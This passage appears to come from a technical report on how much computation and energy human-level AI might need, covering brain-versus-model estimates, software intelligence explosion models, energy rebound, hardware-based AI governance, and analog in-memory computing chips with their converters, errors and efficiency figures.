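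Byrnes tested this idea with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. He estimated that if a tenth of the cortex does similar work, it performs about 3 × 10¹² operations in 0.3 seconds of thought, compared with about 3 × 10¹¹ for a comparable step in GPT-3. GPT-3, the more compact of the two, would then use a tenth as much computation as the brain, although by Cannell's argument it should use more. Cannell replied with estimates of about 3 × 10¹¹ for the brain and 8 × 10¹¹ for GPT-3, which he considered the same within the uncertainty. He added that the brain learned language from perhaps a hundredth as much text, and that this may be what its extra synapses are for. These estimates are too uncertain to settle the argument.

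Evolution may also have missed large savings because neurons are slow. Each step takes about 10 milliseconds, so the brain has time for only a dozen to a hundred steps when it recognises something. A chip can run millions of steps one after another, so it can use methods that brains can't. A machine needs a big table of stored answers to find the sine of an angle in one or two steps, but with a few hundred steps it can calculate the sine using almost no memory. Some of the brain's bulk may be tables of this kind. Byrnes thinks the whole cerebellum, which has half the brain's neurons, is a workaround for slow signals.

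Chess shows how large the savings can be on a narrow task. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said in 2018 that a neural network much smaller than an insect's brain could beat any person at chess. Byrnes found this plausible because a superhuman chess network probably has fewer than 50 million weights, while a honeybee has around a billion synapses. Christiano thinks science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but he says nobody knows how much better.

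### How the estimates compare with the models of 2026

All four estimates date from 2021 to 2023, before AI could do much research. By late 2026 large models were producing original mathematics and speeding up the work of the companies that make them. The leading companies don't publish the sizes of their models, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gives an idea of what an advanced model needs. It stores 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion for each token. At 40 tokens a second, with 4-bit weights, one copy would need:

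- 4 × 10¹² operations a second, a twentieth of what an RTX 4090 can do
- 980 GB read per second, almost exactly the RTX 4090's limit
- 800 GB of memory, as much as 34 RTX 4090s have

The card Byrnes chose has enough arithmetic speed and just enough memory speed, but far too little memory capacity. This supports Cannell's view that memory sets the limit. It also suggests that he overestimated the amount needed, because 800 GB is less than a seventieth of his 60 TB, and 1.6 trillion weights is about 1/190 of the 3 × 10¹⁴ that Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed. The preference for mixtures of experts also fits Cannell's argument about storage, since these models store many weights but use only a small part of them at a time.

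The Metaculus median of 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second now looks much too high. A model like this could use 1,000 times as much computation per token and still need only about a seventieth of that.

Byrnes's main claim remains untested. He was confident that an AI as inventive as von Neumann would need important new ideas, so he wasn't predicting that current language models would shrink to fit a gaming PC. Confirming his estimate would require a model of 10 to 20 GB with comparable ability, and distillation has so far caused clear losses at much smaller reductions in size.

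Companies run their models on far more hardware than the minimum. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* mentions that DeepSeek's smallest setup for generating tokens with its earlier V3 model used 320 processors. If they were H800s, they had 25.6 TB of memory in total. A large group of processors can serve many users at once, which lowers the energy used per user. A single copy of the model could run on much less hardware.

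### Could AI research speed up the gains?

If AI systems can find better algorithms, each efficiency gain allows more of them to run and search for the next gain. Tadepalli asks whether this could cause a "software-driven intelligence explosion", in which progress keeps accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. In his model, that requires two things to improve fast enough.

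Efficiency is the amount of research AI can do with a given amount of computation on tasks it can already handle. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster but has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computation.

For each of these, Tadepalli estimates a "return", the number of times it doubles when the total research effort doubles. A return above 1 means that each round of progress more than pays for the next. For efficiency, he divides the yearly growth in efficiency by the yearly growth in research staff, with both on a logarithmic scale:

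0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

At these rates, efficiency grows 2.5-fold and staff 2.4-fold each year. Doubling the research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the twofold gain needed to keep progress from slowing. The 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so the data are consistent with progress either slowing sharply or accelerating rapidly.

Capability can't be measured as directly, because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli instead uses how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that leading models complete with a 50% success rate. According to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, this task length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to people, and that better software accounts for 46% of the growth in task length. His estimate of the return is 3.45, with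 an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. In 49% of them, both returns were above 1. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency didn't. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose, and the data behind them are weak. The result depends most on the rate of efficiency progress. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

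Other estimates of the return to software research also fall on both sides of the threshold. Tadepalli lists central values from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 4, after considering the same two opposing forces: more AI labour and ideas that get harder to find.

The model leaves out a major obstacle, which is that researchers need computation to test their ideas as well as to run AI assistants. With a fixed number of chips, these experiments could become the bottleneck. The model also leaves out things that could speed up progress, such as AI with better judgement than any person about which ideas to try. If the returns are above 1 and experiments don't get in the way, the thousandfold gain could take much less than the six to twelve years that past rates imply.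 If the return on efficiency is below 1, it would take longer once companies stopped adding researchers and chips.

### Would total power use fall?

Total energy use is the energy per task multiplied by the number of tasks. When a task gets cheaper, people usually do more of it, which economists call the rebound effect. If the energy per task falls tenfold and use triples, the total falls by 70%. If use grows more than tenfold, the total rises. William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that total coal use had risen in this way after steam engines became more efficient.

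AI has been in the second situation so far. The number of tokens Google processes each month grew almost sevenfold in the year to May 2026. The price of a fixed level of ability in open models fell 4.6-fold a year, through improvements in both algorithms and hardware. If Google's energy use per token had fallen that fast, its total energy use for AI would still have risen by nearly half. The actual saving per token was probably smaller, because users kept moving to more capable models.

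Data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's supply, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects this to roughly double by 2030, according to Space Daily's *The energy debate around AI keeps anchoring on the watt-hours* (2026). The IEA's 2026 announcement, *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, describes continued growth despite tightening bottlenecks. EcoPortal's *La AIE revela que la eficiencia de la IA no detiene el* (2026) reports the IEA's findings that greater efficiency isn't stopping the increase and that data centres will use more electricity than Japan by 2030. These totals include non-AI work such as storing files and running websites.

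Electricity also costs too little to limit demand much. Byrnes calculates that an AI using 1,000 times as much power as a brain would use about $2 of electricity an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is less than his local minimum wage.

The 415 terawatt-hours is an average of about 47 GW, enough to run about 8 million copies of the trillion-weight model at 6 kW each, not counting cooling. After a thousandfold gain, each copy would use 6 W, and the same power would run nearly 8 billion, or about one for every person alive. Total power would fall only if people wanted fewer copies than that, or were content with models of today's ability.

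### What small hardware would mean for oversight

Governments could track advanced AI more easily if it ran only on thousands of specialised processors in large data centres. Byrnes argues that if a gaming PC is enough, the technology will be "abundant and ungovernable" without extreme surveillance. NVIDIA had apparently sold 130,000 RTX 4090s by the time he wrote, mostly to individuals.

A limit on hardware would also allow more capable AI as algorithms improved. *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap* (2026) describes a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, to restrict hardware that can do 15,840 trillion operations a second or more. That is about the speed of sixteen H100s, which together have enough memory for the trillion-weight model. After a hundredfold gain that also shrank the weights, a machine just under the limit could run about a hundred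 such models, or one that would have needed 1,600 H100s before the gain. The proposal also covers chips made with 28-nanometre or finer processes, which would include the RTX 4090 but also the chips in most recent phones and laptops.

The essay also argues that an AI with ethical judgement needs more hardware than one without, so a hardware limit could fall between those two amounts and allow only the AI without ethical judgement, which is the dangerous kind. This is a problem only if ethical judgement takes up a substantial part of a model, which nobody has established.

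One reply to Byrnes is that if a gaming PC can run a human-level AI, a data centre can run a far more capable one, which responsible organisations could use to protect everyone else. Byrnes doubts that they would. Whether an AI can help someone start a pandemic depends on its own ability, not on how capable other systems are, and defenders may fail to coordinate or never try. He points out that governments haven't banned research that makes viruses more dangerous, and that most capable people and powerful institutions aren't working on the problem.

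Large operators could also lose some of their advantage. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI* suggests that the memory bottleneck may help a few large companies dominate the market, because they have enough users to serve many of them each time the weights are read. On the six-card machine, this sharing cuts the power per person from 6,000 W to 78 W. Someone whose model already ran on 6 W at home would have much less to gain from a data centre.

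Training may remain easier to monitor than use. A human engineer takes about 20 years to raise, so by Byrnes's count learning takes only about 20 times as much computation as a year of work. For language models, he cites an estimate of several hundred million for the ratio. If that gap persists, only large organisations will be able to train advanced models from scratch, and governments could monitor those organisations. But Byrnes expects the trained weights to leak eventually, and adapting a leaked model takes far less computation than training a new one.

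## How does computing inside memory work?

In-memory computing multiplies inputs by weights in the memory cells that store the weights, so the weights never move to a processor. When the six-card machine serves one user, fetching weights takes about 120 of the 150 J it uses per token. In-memory computing is meant to eliminate that energy use, but most designs calculate with electric currents, and converting the results back into digital numbers takes additional energy.

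### The crossbar

A crossbar is a grid of row and column wires with a memory cell at each crossing. Each cell stores a weight as a conductance, which measures how easily current flows through it. A calculation takes four steps:

1. Input circuits turn each input number into a voltage on one row.
2. Each cell passes a current equal to the row's voltage times the cell's conductance (Ohm's law), which multiplies the input by the weight.
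3. The currents from all the cells in a column flow into the same wire and add up (Kirchhoff's current law).
4. An analog-to-digital converter (ADC) at the end of each column turns the total current into a digital number.

Suppose a layer has two inputs, 1 and 2, and two outputs, A and B. The weights are 3 and −1 for A, and −2 and 4 for B, so the crossbar should produce

A = 3 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 1

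B = (−2) × 1 + 4 × 2 = 6

A conductance can't be negative. The usual solution, described in *Learning Dynamics in Memristor-Based Equilibrium Propagation* (2025), is to give each output one column for positive weights and another for negative ones. If 0.1 volts stands for an input of 1 and 10 microsiemens (µS) stands for a weight of 1, then 1 microamp (µA) of current stands for 1 in the result.

| | Voltage | A, positive | A, negative | B, positive | B, negative |
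|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.1 V | 30 µS | 0 | 0 | 20 µS |
| Row 2 | 0.2 V | 0 | 10 µS | 40 µS | 0 |
| Total current | | 3 µA | 2 µA | 8 µA | 2 µA |

Subtracting each negative column from its positive partner gives 3 − 2 = 1 for A and 8 − 2 = 6 for B. Real cells never reach exactly zero conductance, but the small amount that remains is similar in both cells of a pair, so it mostly cancels.

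The cells themselves use very little energy. In this example they draw 2.5 microwatts, so a 10-nanosecond reading uses 0.025 pJ, or about 0.006 pJ for each of the four multiply-accumulates (MACs), compared with 0.25 to 1 pJ for a digital MAC.

A designer can also keep the voltage fixed, vary how long it is applied, and measure the total charge. An input of 2 then gets a pulse twice as long as an input of 1.

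Pyo (2026), in *RRAM-Based Neuromorphic Devices for Artificial-Intelligence Hardware*, points out that only the analog part of a crossbar multiplies a whole table of weights in one step, however large the table, although descriptions often say this of the whole crossbar. The converters take time, the currents need time to settle, and designs that feed in their inputs one bit at a time repeat the process for every bit.

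A layer of a large model doesn't fit on one crossbar, so designers split its weights among many and add the partial results digitally. Karfakis and Gupta (2026) simulate crossbars with 512 rows and 512 columns in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*. A trillion weights would fill nearly 4 million crossbars of this size with one cell per weight, or nearly 8 million with two.

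### Which cells can hold the weights?

Phase-change memory stores a weight in a tiny piece of material that a current can heat. If the material cools slowly, it crystallises and conducts well, and if it cools quickly, it stays disordered and conducts badly. Resistive memory has a thin insulating layer between two metal contacts. A voltage makes a conducting filament grow through the layer, and in most designs the opposite voltage breaks it. Flash traps electric charge that changes how well a transistor conducts. Magnetic memory has two magnetic layers and conducts better when they point the same way. All four are non-volatile, meaning they keep their contents without power. Static RAM (SRAM), the usual memory on processor chips, normally holds each bit in six transistors and loses it when the power goes off.

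Phase-change, resistive and flash cells can also hold intermediate values. In resistive memory, the writing circuit controls the value by limiting the current while the filament grows, or by widening the gap left when the filament breaks (Ielmini and Pedretti, 2025, *Resistive Switching Random-Access Memory (RRAM)*). A magnetic cell has only two states. They are hard to tell apart because their resistances differ only two- to threefold, compared with over a hundredfold in many phase-change cells (Neuner, Padberg and colleagues, 2025, *A Comparative Study of Digital Memristor-Based Processing-In-Memory*).

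The areas, write energies and endurance figures below come from Hajisadeghi, Talafy and Zarandi (2026), in *Nanoscale Memristive Devices*. F is the width of the smallest feature the manufacturing process can make.

| Cell | Area | Bits per cell | Power to keep data | Energy to write one bit | Writes before wearing out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM | Over 100 F² | 1 | Constant leakage | 0.001 pJ | Over 10¹⁵ |
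| Flash | 4 F² (stacked in layers) | 3 or 4 in many storage drives | None | 0.01 pJ | Over 10⁴ |
| Phase-change | 4–30 F² | About 4 | None | 10 pJ | 10⁸–10⁹ |
| Resistive | 4–12 F² | About 4 | None | 0.05 pJ | 10⁵–10¹¹ |
| Magnetic | 6–40 F² | 1 | None | 0.05 pJ | Over 10¹⁵ |

Several of these figures are better than a working machine would achieve. The 4 bits for phase-change and resistive cells is the effective precision Karfakis and Gupta calculate for one day after programming. Researchers have set a single resistive device to 2,048 different levels, or 11 bits, according to *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026), but millions of cells are much harder to control than one. For endurance, *Pr1–x Ca x MnO3‑Based Memristive Heterostructures* cites claims of up to 10¹⁵ writes for single resistive devices in laboratories, but only about 10⁶ for commercial memory.

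Non-volatile memory still uses some standby power. Pyo notes that its cells leak a little current whenever the rows and columns are powered for use, and that the surrounding circuits draw power too.

Resistive memory's density advantage over SRAM also shrinks once the rest of the array is included. A resistive cell takes up about a tenth of the area of an SRAM cell, or less. But *Probabilistic Memory for Trustworthy Edge Intelligence* (2026) reports that in a simulated 32-kilobyte array with 4-bit converters, resistive memory needed only 40% less area per bit than SRAM, presumably because the converters and other circuits take up much of the space.

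The energy needed to write the weights hardly matters if they stay in place. At 10 pJ per bit, writing a trillion 8-bit weights into phase-change memory takes 80 J, less than the six-card machine uses for one token when it serves one user. Accurate writing would take more energy because it requires repeated pulses and checks, but the machine only has to do it when the model changes. A machine with too few cells for the whole model would have to keep loading new weights. If it rewrote each cell once per token, at 40 tokens a second, a cell good for a million writes would last about seven hours.

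### Analog, digital and nearby memory

The crossbar above is analog because currents represent the numbers. Digital in-memory computing instead puts small logic circuits among the memory cells to multiply and add the stored bits exactly. This avoids analog noise and needs no ADCs, but it takes more transistors. One SRAM design uses twelve transistors per cell and reaches up to 254 TOPS/W, or 0.004 pJ per operation, according to *Binary-Weighted Neural Networks Using FeRAM Array for Low-Power AI Computing*. The same tradeoff applies to magnetic memory, where the review *MRAM* describes digital versions as more precise and robust but with more circuits for sensing, adding and control.

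Non-volatile cells can also do digital logic themselves. In some of the schemes that Neuner and colleagues review, voltages across several cells switch the resistance of another cell, which then holds the answer. Each step can write to a cell, and a cell can be written only a limited number of times, so calculations with many steps wear the cells out sooner.

IBM's NorthPole and the chips made by Groq and Cerebras place a lot of SRAM close to ordinary digital arithmetic circuits instead of doing either of these things. The weights still have to move, but only a short distance across the chip, which saves energy. Capacity is again the main difficulty. *A Super Memory Processing Unit Based on 3D Stacking and Hybrid Bonding* reports that Groq's chip has 230 MB of memory and that a model with 70 GB of weights would fill about 300 of them. The trillion-weight model would need more than 4,000.

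### Why larger arrays save energy, up to a point

A crossbar with N rows and N columns performs N² MACs each time it is used, but it needs only about N input signals and N conversions. The energy for each MAC is therefore roughly

energy per MAC = cell energy + (energy per input + energy per conversion) ÷ N

Suppose each input signal takes 1 pJ and each conversion takes 4 pJ. Together they add 0.08 pJ to each MAC in a 64 × 64 array but 0.01 pJ in a 512 × 512 array. By this calculation, designers should make arrays as large as they can.

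However, larger arrays need more precise converters. *Fundamental Limits on Energy-Delay-Accuracy of In-memory Architectures in Inference Applications* (2020) estimates a converter's energy with a formula that, if the converter covers the full supply voltage, reduces to

energy per conversion = k₁ × bits + k₂ × 4^bits

where k₁ and k₂ are constants. At low precision the first term dominates, and an extra bit is cheap. At high precision the converter has to distinguish levels so close together that electrical noise blurs them. The second term then dominates, and each extra bit quadruples the energy.

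The number of bits depends on how precisely the designer wants to read the total. *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* gives the example of a column of 256 cells with 32 levels each. Telling all the possible totals apart takes about log₂(32 × 256) = 13 bits. Doubling the number of rows adds another bit. If the extra bit quadruples the energy of a conversion, the conversion energy per MAC doubles.

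Designers can use fewer bits because the most extreme totals almost never occur. Positive and negative products largely cancel, so a typical total grows with the square root of the number of rows, while the largest possible total grows in proportion to the number of rows. With four times as many rows, typical totals cover half as much of the converter's range, and one extra bit makes up for this. The conversion then takes four times the energy and serves four times as many MACs, so once noise sets the limit, a larger array does not reduce the conversion energy per MAC.

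Andrulis, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined this trade-off in *Modeling Analog-Digital-Converter Energy and Area for Compute-In-Memory Accelerator Design*, using a model fitted to published converters. They compared designs that add as many as 128, 512, 2,048 or 8,192 values, with 6-, 7-, 8- and 9-bit converters respectively. Across all layers of ResNet18, an image-recognition network, the two middle designs used the least energy. The smallest design needed too many conversions, and the largest used energy-intensive converters even on layers too small to fill it.

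Accuracy collapses if the converters don't improve as the array grows. *SMART-AIMC* (Chen, Stouraiti and Verma, 2026) simulated a language model with 7 billion weights on arrays of different heights, using a mix of 9- and 12-bit converters. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| | Digital | 128 rows | 256 rows | 512 rows | 1,024 rows | 2,048 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
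| Perplexity | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 12 | 344 |

At 512 rows, replacing the 9-bit converters with 8-bit ones raised perplexity from 7 to 310. Karfakis and Gupta get good results from 6-bit converters on arrays of the same height, but they fit each converter's range to the totals it usually receives, while Chen and colleagues keep the range fixed. Narrowing the range may not save much energy, because in the full version of the formula above, halving the range quadruples the second term, just as adding a bit does.

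Analog-to-digital converters take up to 60% of the energy in recent analog in-memory chips, according to *Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing* (Kavishwar and Shanbhag, 2025). In the paper's model of a column that adds 256 one-bit products, better placement of the converter's levels gave a more accurate result with 3 fewer bits of precision.

Headline efficiency figures depend heavily on precision. *A Reconfigurable Computing In-Memory Macro with Charge-sharing-based Weighted Accumulator* (2026) reports 1,023 TOPS/W for an SRAM array with 1-bit inputs, 2-bit weights and 1-bit outputs. With 7-bit inputs, 4-bit weights and 7-bit outputs, the same array reaches 8.4 TOPS/W, about 120 times less. Part of the drop occurs because multiplying 7 bits by 4 takes 14 times as many one-bit multiplications as multiplying 1 bit by 2. The remaining factor of about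 9 probably comes largely from the more precise conversions.

The wires also limit the size of an array. Current flowing through a wire loses some voltage, so cells far from the end of a column receive less than they should and pass too little current. Suppose that each stretch of column wire between two cells has a resistance of 1 ohm, and that each cell passes 2 µA from a 0.2-volt input. The lost voltage at the far end is then roughly

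1 ohm × 2 µA × N² ÷ 2

With 64 rows, the voltage loss is 4 millivolts, or 2% of the input. With 256 rows, it is 66 millivolts, or a third. Cells that conduct less would reduce the loss, but smaller currents are harder to measure.

### Errors and how to correct them

Even a small array makes errors. Programming error leaves a cell with a slightly different conductance from the intended one. Read noise makes its current fluctuate from one reading to the next. The conductance also drifts over hours and days, especially in phase-change memory, and the voltage lost in the wires adds an error that depends on the cell's position and on the currents through the other cells.

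Storing each weight as the difference between two cells' conductances removes some of this. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the two cells age together, so any change they share cancels. The change cancels if both conductances shift by the same amount, but if both fall by 10%, the difference between them also falls by 10%.

Karfakis and Gupta simulated how these errors affect already trained models, assuming resistive cells, 6-bit converters and a day's wait after programming. The accuracy of Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion weights, fell from 74.4% to 27.0% on four multiple-choice tests, which is close to guessing. An image-recognition model's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 37.4%.

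One remedy is to train the model to tolerate errors. Developers add random errors like the chip's during training, so that the model learns weights that still work despite them. This requires suitable training data and a lot of computation. Karfakis and Gupta cite one project that trained its models on billions of tokens.

One proposal would correct the errors without retraining the model. Before programming the chip, software finds the average input to each layer. The chip subtracts this average from every input and adds its known contribution back digitally, so the array processes only the difference from the average. The software also mixes the weights so that a few large ones don't force the rest into a small part of the conductance range. This mixing also evens out the totals that reach the converters, and digital circuits undo it afterwards. For phase-change cells, one more multiplication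 corrects for the average drift.

In the simulation described above, this raised Phi-4 to 72.2% and the image model to 82.9%, both within about two points of their original scores, for less than 1% more operations. On two image-recognition networks, this correction scored within about a point of training, and slightly higher when the cells were resistive. On two language models, training still worked better:

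| | Uncorrected | Corrected afterwards | Trained to tolerate errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.9% | 78.4% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36.4% | 42.8% | 45.5% |

Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* that a model must be trained, or at least fine-tuned, on the particular system that will run it, because every chip has different errors. Karfakis and Gupta's results suggest that this isn't always necessary, but they come from simulated chips, and the longest test covers only five days without reprogramming. The image models lost at most 1.7 points in that time, and a small language model lost more. A machine meant to run for years would probably need its weights refreshed from time to time.

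### What stays outside the array

A crossbar only multiplies and adds. Between layers, a network also applies a simple non-linear function, called an activation function, to each result and rescales the numbers. Digital circuits usually do this work, which is one reason every layer needs converters. Ulmann and colleagues say that an ideal analog machine would stay analog until the final output, but small errors would then build up from layer to layer.

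The arrays also have to exchange results. This takes much less traffic than moving weights, because a 512 × 512 array takes in 512 numbers and sends out 512 while using 262,144 weights. If each number is one byte and travels a centimetre, which takes 8 pJ by the earlier estimate for chip wiring, the traffic adds about 0.03 pJ per MAC. That is small compared with the energy needed to fetch a weight, but about five times the energy the cells used in the worked example.

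Attention, the step in which a language model uses earlier text to process each new token, is harder to compute this way. It multiplies the new token's data by the contents of the key-value cache, which grows with every token, so there is no fixed table of weights to store in advance. Most designs therefore use digital circuits for attention.

In Chen and colleagues' model, for a prompt of 2,048 tokens, the arrays do 92% of the operations in each block of the network, and digital circuits do the other 8%, nearly all of it attention. With 12-bit converters, the modelled efficiencies imply that the arrays use about 53 millijoules and the digital circuits about 55. The arrays and their supporting circuits are 6.5 times as efficient as the digital baseline, but the whole block, including attention, is only about 3.7 times as efficient. Chen and Verma are affiliated with EnCharge AI, which develops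 analog in-memory chips, so they have no obvious reason to understate the benefit.

An array could hold the cache if the machine wrote each new token's data into it. Wear might not be the main obstacle for one user. At 40 tokens a second, a cache with room for 10,000 tokens would rewrite each cell about every four minutes, so cells good for a million writes would last about eight years. Long prompts would shorten that lifetime, because the machine processes them much faster than it writes answers. Manea, Wen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Content-addressable memories as a computing primitive for today's AI and beyond* that cells which are quick to write tend to be large or volatile, while dense non-volatile cells are slow to write and wear out.

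Noise is a more immediate problem. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference*, simulated an analog cache with noise based on measurements of hundreds of chips. The noise raised the perplexity of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, from 10.6 to 21.5. Most of the damage came from errors in the first few tokens, which the model uses constantly, and in the most recent ones. Their design therefore keeps the first 8 tokens and the latest 120 in digital memory and leaves the rest in the analog array. Across nine models, this lowered the average perplexity from 33.9 to 12.0, compared with 11.1 without noise.

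## What have in-memory chips achieved so far?

In-memory chips have run small neural networks almost as accurately as software, but they hold far fewer weights than a large language model needs. The largest of the chips compared below holds 76 million, less than a ten-thousandth as many as the trillion-weight model. The newest, from IBM and the memory maker Micron, packs weights about 12 times as densely as the densest earlier chip but doesn't use less energy per operation.

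### IBM and Micron's flash chip

*3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip that joins 3D NAND flash, which stacks its memory cells in many layers, to a logic die, whose circuits send in the inputs and convert the results. Tiny copper pads on the two surfaces bond directly to each other, so each part can be made with the manufacturing process that suits it.

Before the chip can calculate, the team erases a block of flash and sets its cells one at a time, each to one of 16 levels of conductance. For each step of a calculation, the chip selects one layer in each of four arrays and feeds in 8-bit inputs one bit at a time. The currents add up along the columns, as in any crossbar. Each column has its own converter, which turns the current into a number by counting how many times it fills a small capacitor. Some charge is usually left over after each bit. Discarding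 it loses part of the result, and a circuit that keeps it for the next bit markedly reduced the errors.

Each weight takes four cells, on two rows and two columns, so that both inputs and weights can be negative. A layer with 1,024 rows and 512 columns therefore holds 512 × 256 weights, and the whole chip holds

4 arrays × 48 layers × 512 × 256 ≈ 25 million weights

The paper writes this as 24M because it counts a million as 1,024 × 1,024.

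Each step takes 360 nanoseconds and uses only one layer of each array, so the chip needs 48 steps, or 17 microseconds, to use all its weights once. At this speed, it performs 2.92 trillion operations a second at 4.2 TOPS/W, which works out to about 0.7 W in total and 0.48 pJ per MAC.

Sixteen levels can represent 4 bits, but errors make the results only about as good as exact arithmetic with 3- to 4-bit weights. At 360 nanoseconds per step, the results are equivalent to those with 3-bit weights. Longer steps reduce the errors but use more energy. The size of the errors also depends on the data, and in these tests 90% of the inputs were zero.

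Narayanan and colleagues then programmed the chip with an image-recognition network of 11 million weights and tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 categories.

| | Flash chip | Software |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.96% | 96.39% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.57% | 79.8% |

The loss is small on the easier test and noticeable on the harder one. The chip did all the multiplication by stored weights, and an ordinary computer did the rest of the network's computation.

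The density, 4.8 million weights per square millimetre, is partly an estimate. It is the number of weights divided by 5 mm², the area of the circuits that a calculation needs, but the test chip is considerably larger. The flash cells take up only about 0.25 mm², so smaller circuits would raise the density. Narayanan and colleagues expect to shrink the circuits by removing features that only a test chip needs.

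### Comparison with earlier chips

The table uses the comparison in Narayanan and colleagues' paper. All the efficiency figures are for 8-bit inputs.

| Memory | Process | Weights | Weights per mm² | Time per step | TOPS/W | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D NAND flash (2026) | 14 nm | 24 million | 4.8 million | 360 ns | 4.2 | 4.1% |
| Phase-change, 34 arrays (2023) | 14 nm | 8.5 million | 66,000 | 256 ns | 20 | 7.4% |
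| Phase-change, 64 cores (2023) | 14 nm | 4 million | 28,000 | 133 ns | 9.8 | 2.7% |
| Resistive (2025) | 65 nm | 64,000 | 3,900 | 576 ns | 20.7 | About 7% |
| NOR flash (2022) | 40 nm | 76 million | 410,000 | 9,600 ns | 5.2 | Not given |
| Static RAM (2026) | 16 nm | 128,000 | 137,000 | 1.3 ns | 62.8 | None (digital) |

The stacked flash is clearly the densest. A trillion weights would cover about 0.2 square metres of it, compared with about 15 square metres of the 34-array phase-change chip. That chip can store each weight in two cells instead of four, which would halve the area needed. The figure of 28,000 for the 64-core chip seems to be based on its whole surface. The density would be about 100,000 if calculated from the 40.7 mm² that the paper lists.

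Narayanan and colleagues' chip has the lowest efficiency in the table, at about a fifth of the best phase-change figure, though they call it similar to earlier non-volatile designs. The NOR flash chip also holds three times as many weights, because it is much larger. According to Wright and colleagues, the largest programmable arrays before the stacked chip held about a million weights each, and no chip held 100 million. The stacked chip doesn't break that limit, but it makes it plausible that a later one will.

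### How to read a TOPS/W figure

An efficiency figure for one array leaves out much of what a working machine needs. In *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription*, Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues (2023) measured how much the efficiency falls on the 34-array phase-change chip. They spread a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights over five of these chips.

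| What the figure covers | TOPS/W |
|---|---|
| One array at its peak | 20.0 |
| The most efficient of the five chips, running the network | 12.4 |
| All five chips | 7.09 |
| All five chips and the digital processing | 6.94 |

The most energy-efficient chip was the one that held the most weights. The least efficient used only 13 of its 34 arrays but still had to power its communication circuits. Digital processing hardly changes the overall efficiency because the arrays do about 325 times as many operations. The energy for this processing is estimated, because the chips have no digital processors and a separate computer did that work.

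The 64-core chip is more complete. According to IBM Research, every core has small digital units for activation functions and scaling, and a larger digital processor sits in the middle of the chip. The problem, in the words of an IBM talk's title, is that *tile efficiency is not system efficiency*.

Precision affects the efficiency of these chips too. The title of the paper on the static RAM chip, which can work with 1 to 8 bits, gives 444 TOPS/W, but the chip reaches only a seventh of that, 62.8 TOPS/W, at 8 bits. Designers can also make analog chips more efficient by accepting more errors. Ambrogio and colleagues raised their best chip from 12.4 to 15.4 TOPS/W by halving the time it spent collecting current, and the share of words the system got wrong rose by about one percentage point.

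For static RAM, it also matters whether the figure includes loading the weights. At 62.8 TOPS/W, a MAC takes 0.03 pJ. But the chip holds only 128,000 weights, so a large model would have to keep bringing in new ones from other memory. Fetching an 8-bit weight from high-bandwidth memory takes about 55 pJ. If the chip uses each weight once before replacing it, the efficiency is

2 operations ÷ (55 + 0.03) pJ ≈ 0.04 TOPS/W

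If it uses each weight 100 times, the efficiency rises to about 3.4 TOPS/W. Non-volatile chips avoid this loss as long as the whole model fits on them.

### Comparison with graphics processors

At peak speed, current graphics processors are about as efficient as the flash chip, which performs 4.2 trillion operations a second per watt (TOPS/W). NVIDIA rates its B200 at about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second for about 1,000 W, or 4.5 TOPS/W, and at twice that with 4-bit numbers. The flash chip's precision is between those two cases, with 8-bit inputs and roughly 3-bit weights. Its 4.2 TOPS/W covers only the chip, whereas NVIDIA's 1,000 W also powers the memory.

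A graphics processor approaches its peak efficiency only when it reads the weights once for many requests. An analog array is equally efficient with one request or many, because it repeats the whole step for each. The table below compares the two. For the graphics processor, it uses the earlier fitted figures of 120 pJ per byte fetched and 1 pJ per MAC, with 4-bit weights. The last column assumes that a system built from flash chips would lose efficiency by the same factor as the phase-change system, which fell from 20.0 to 6.94 TOPS/W.

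| Requests sharing each reading | Graphics processor, energy per MAC | Advantage of the flash chip alone | Advantage of a flash system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 pJ | 130-fold | 45-fold |
| 10 | 7 pJ | 15-fold | 5-fold |
| 100 | 1.6 pJ | 3-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 1,000 | 1.06 pJ | 2-fold | None (0.8-fold) |

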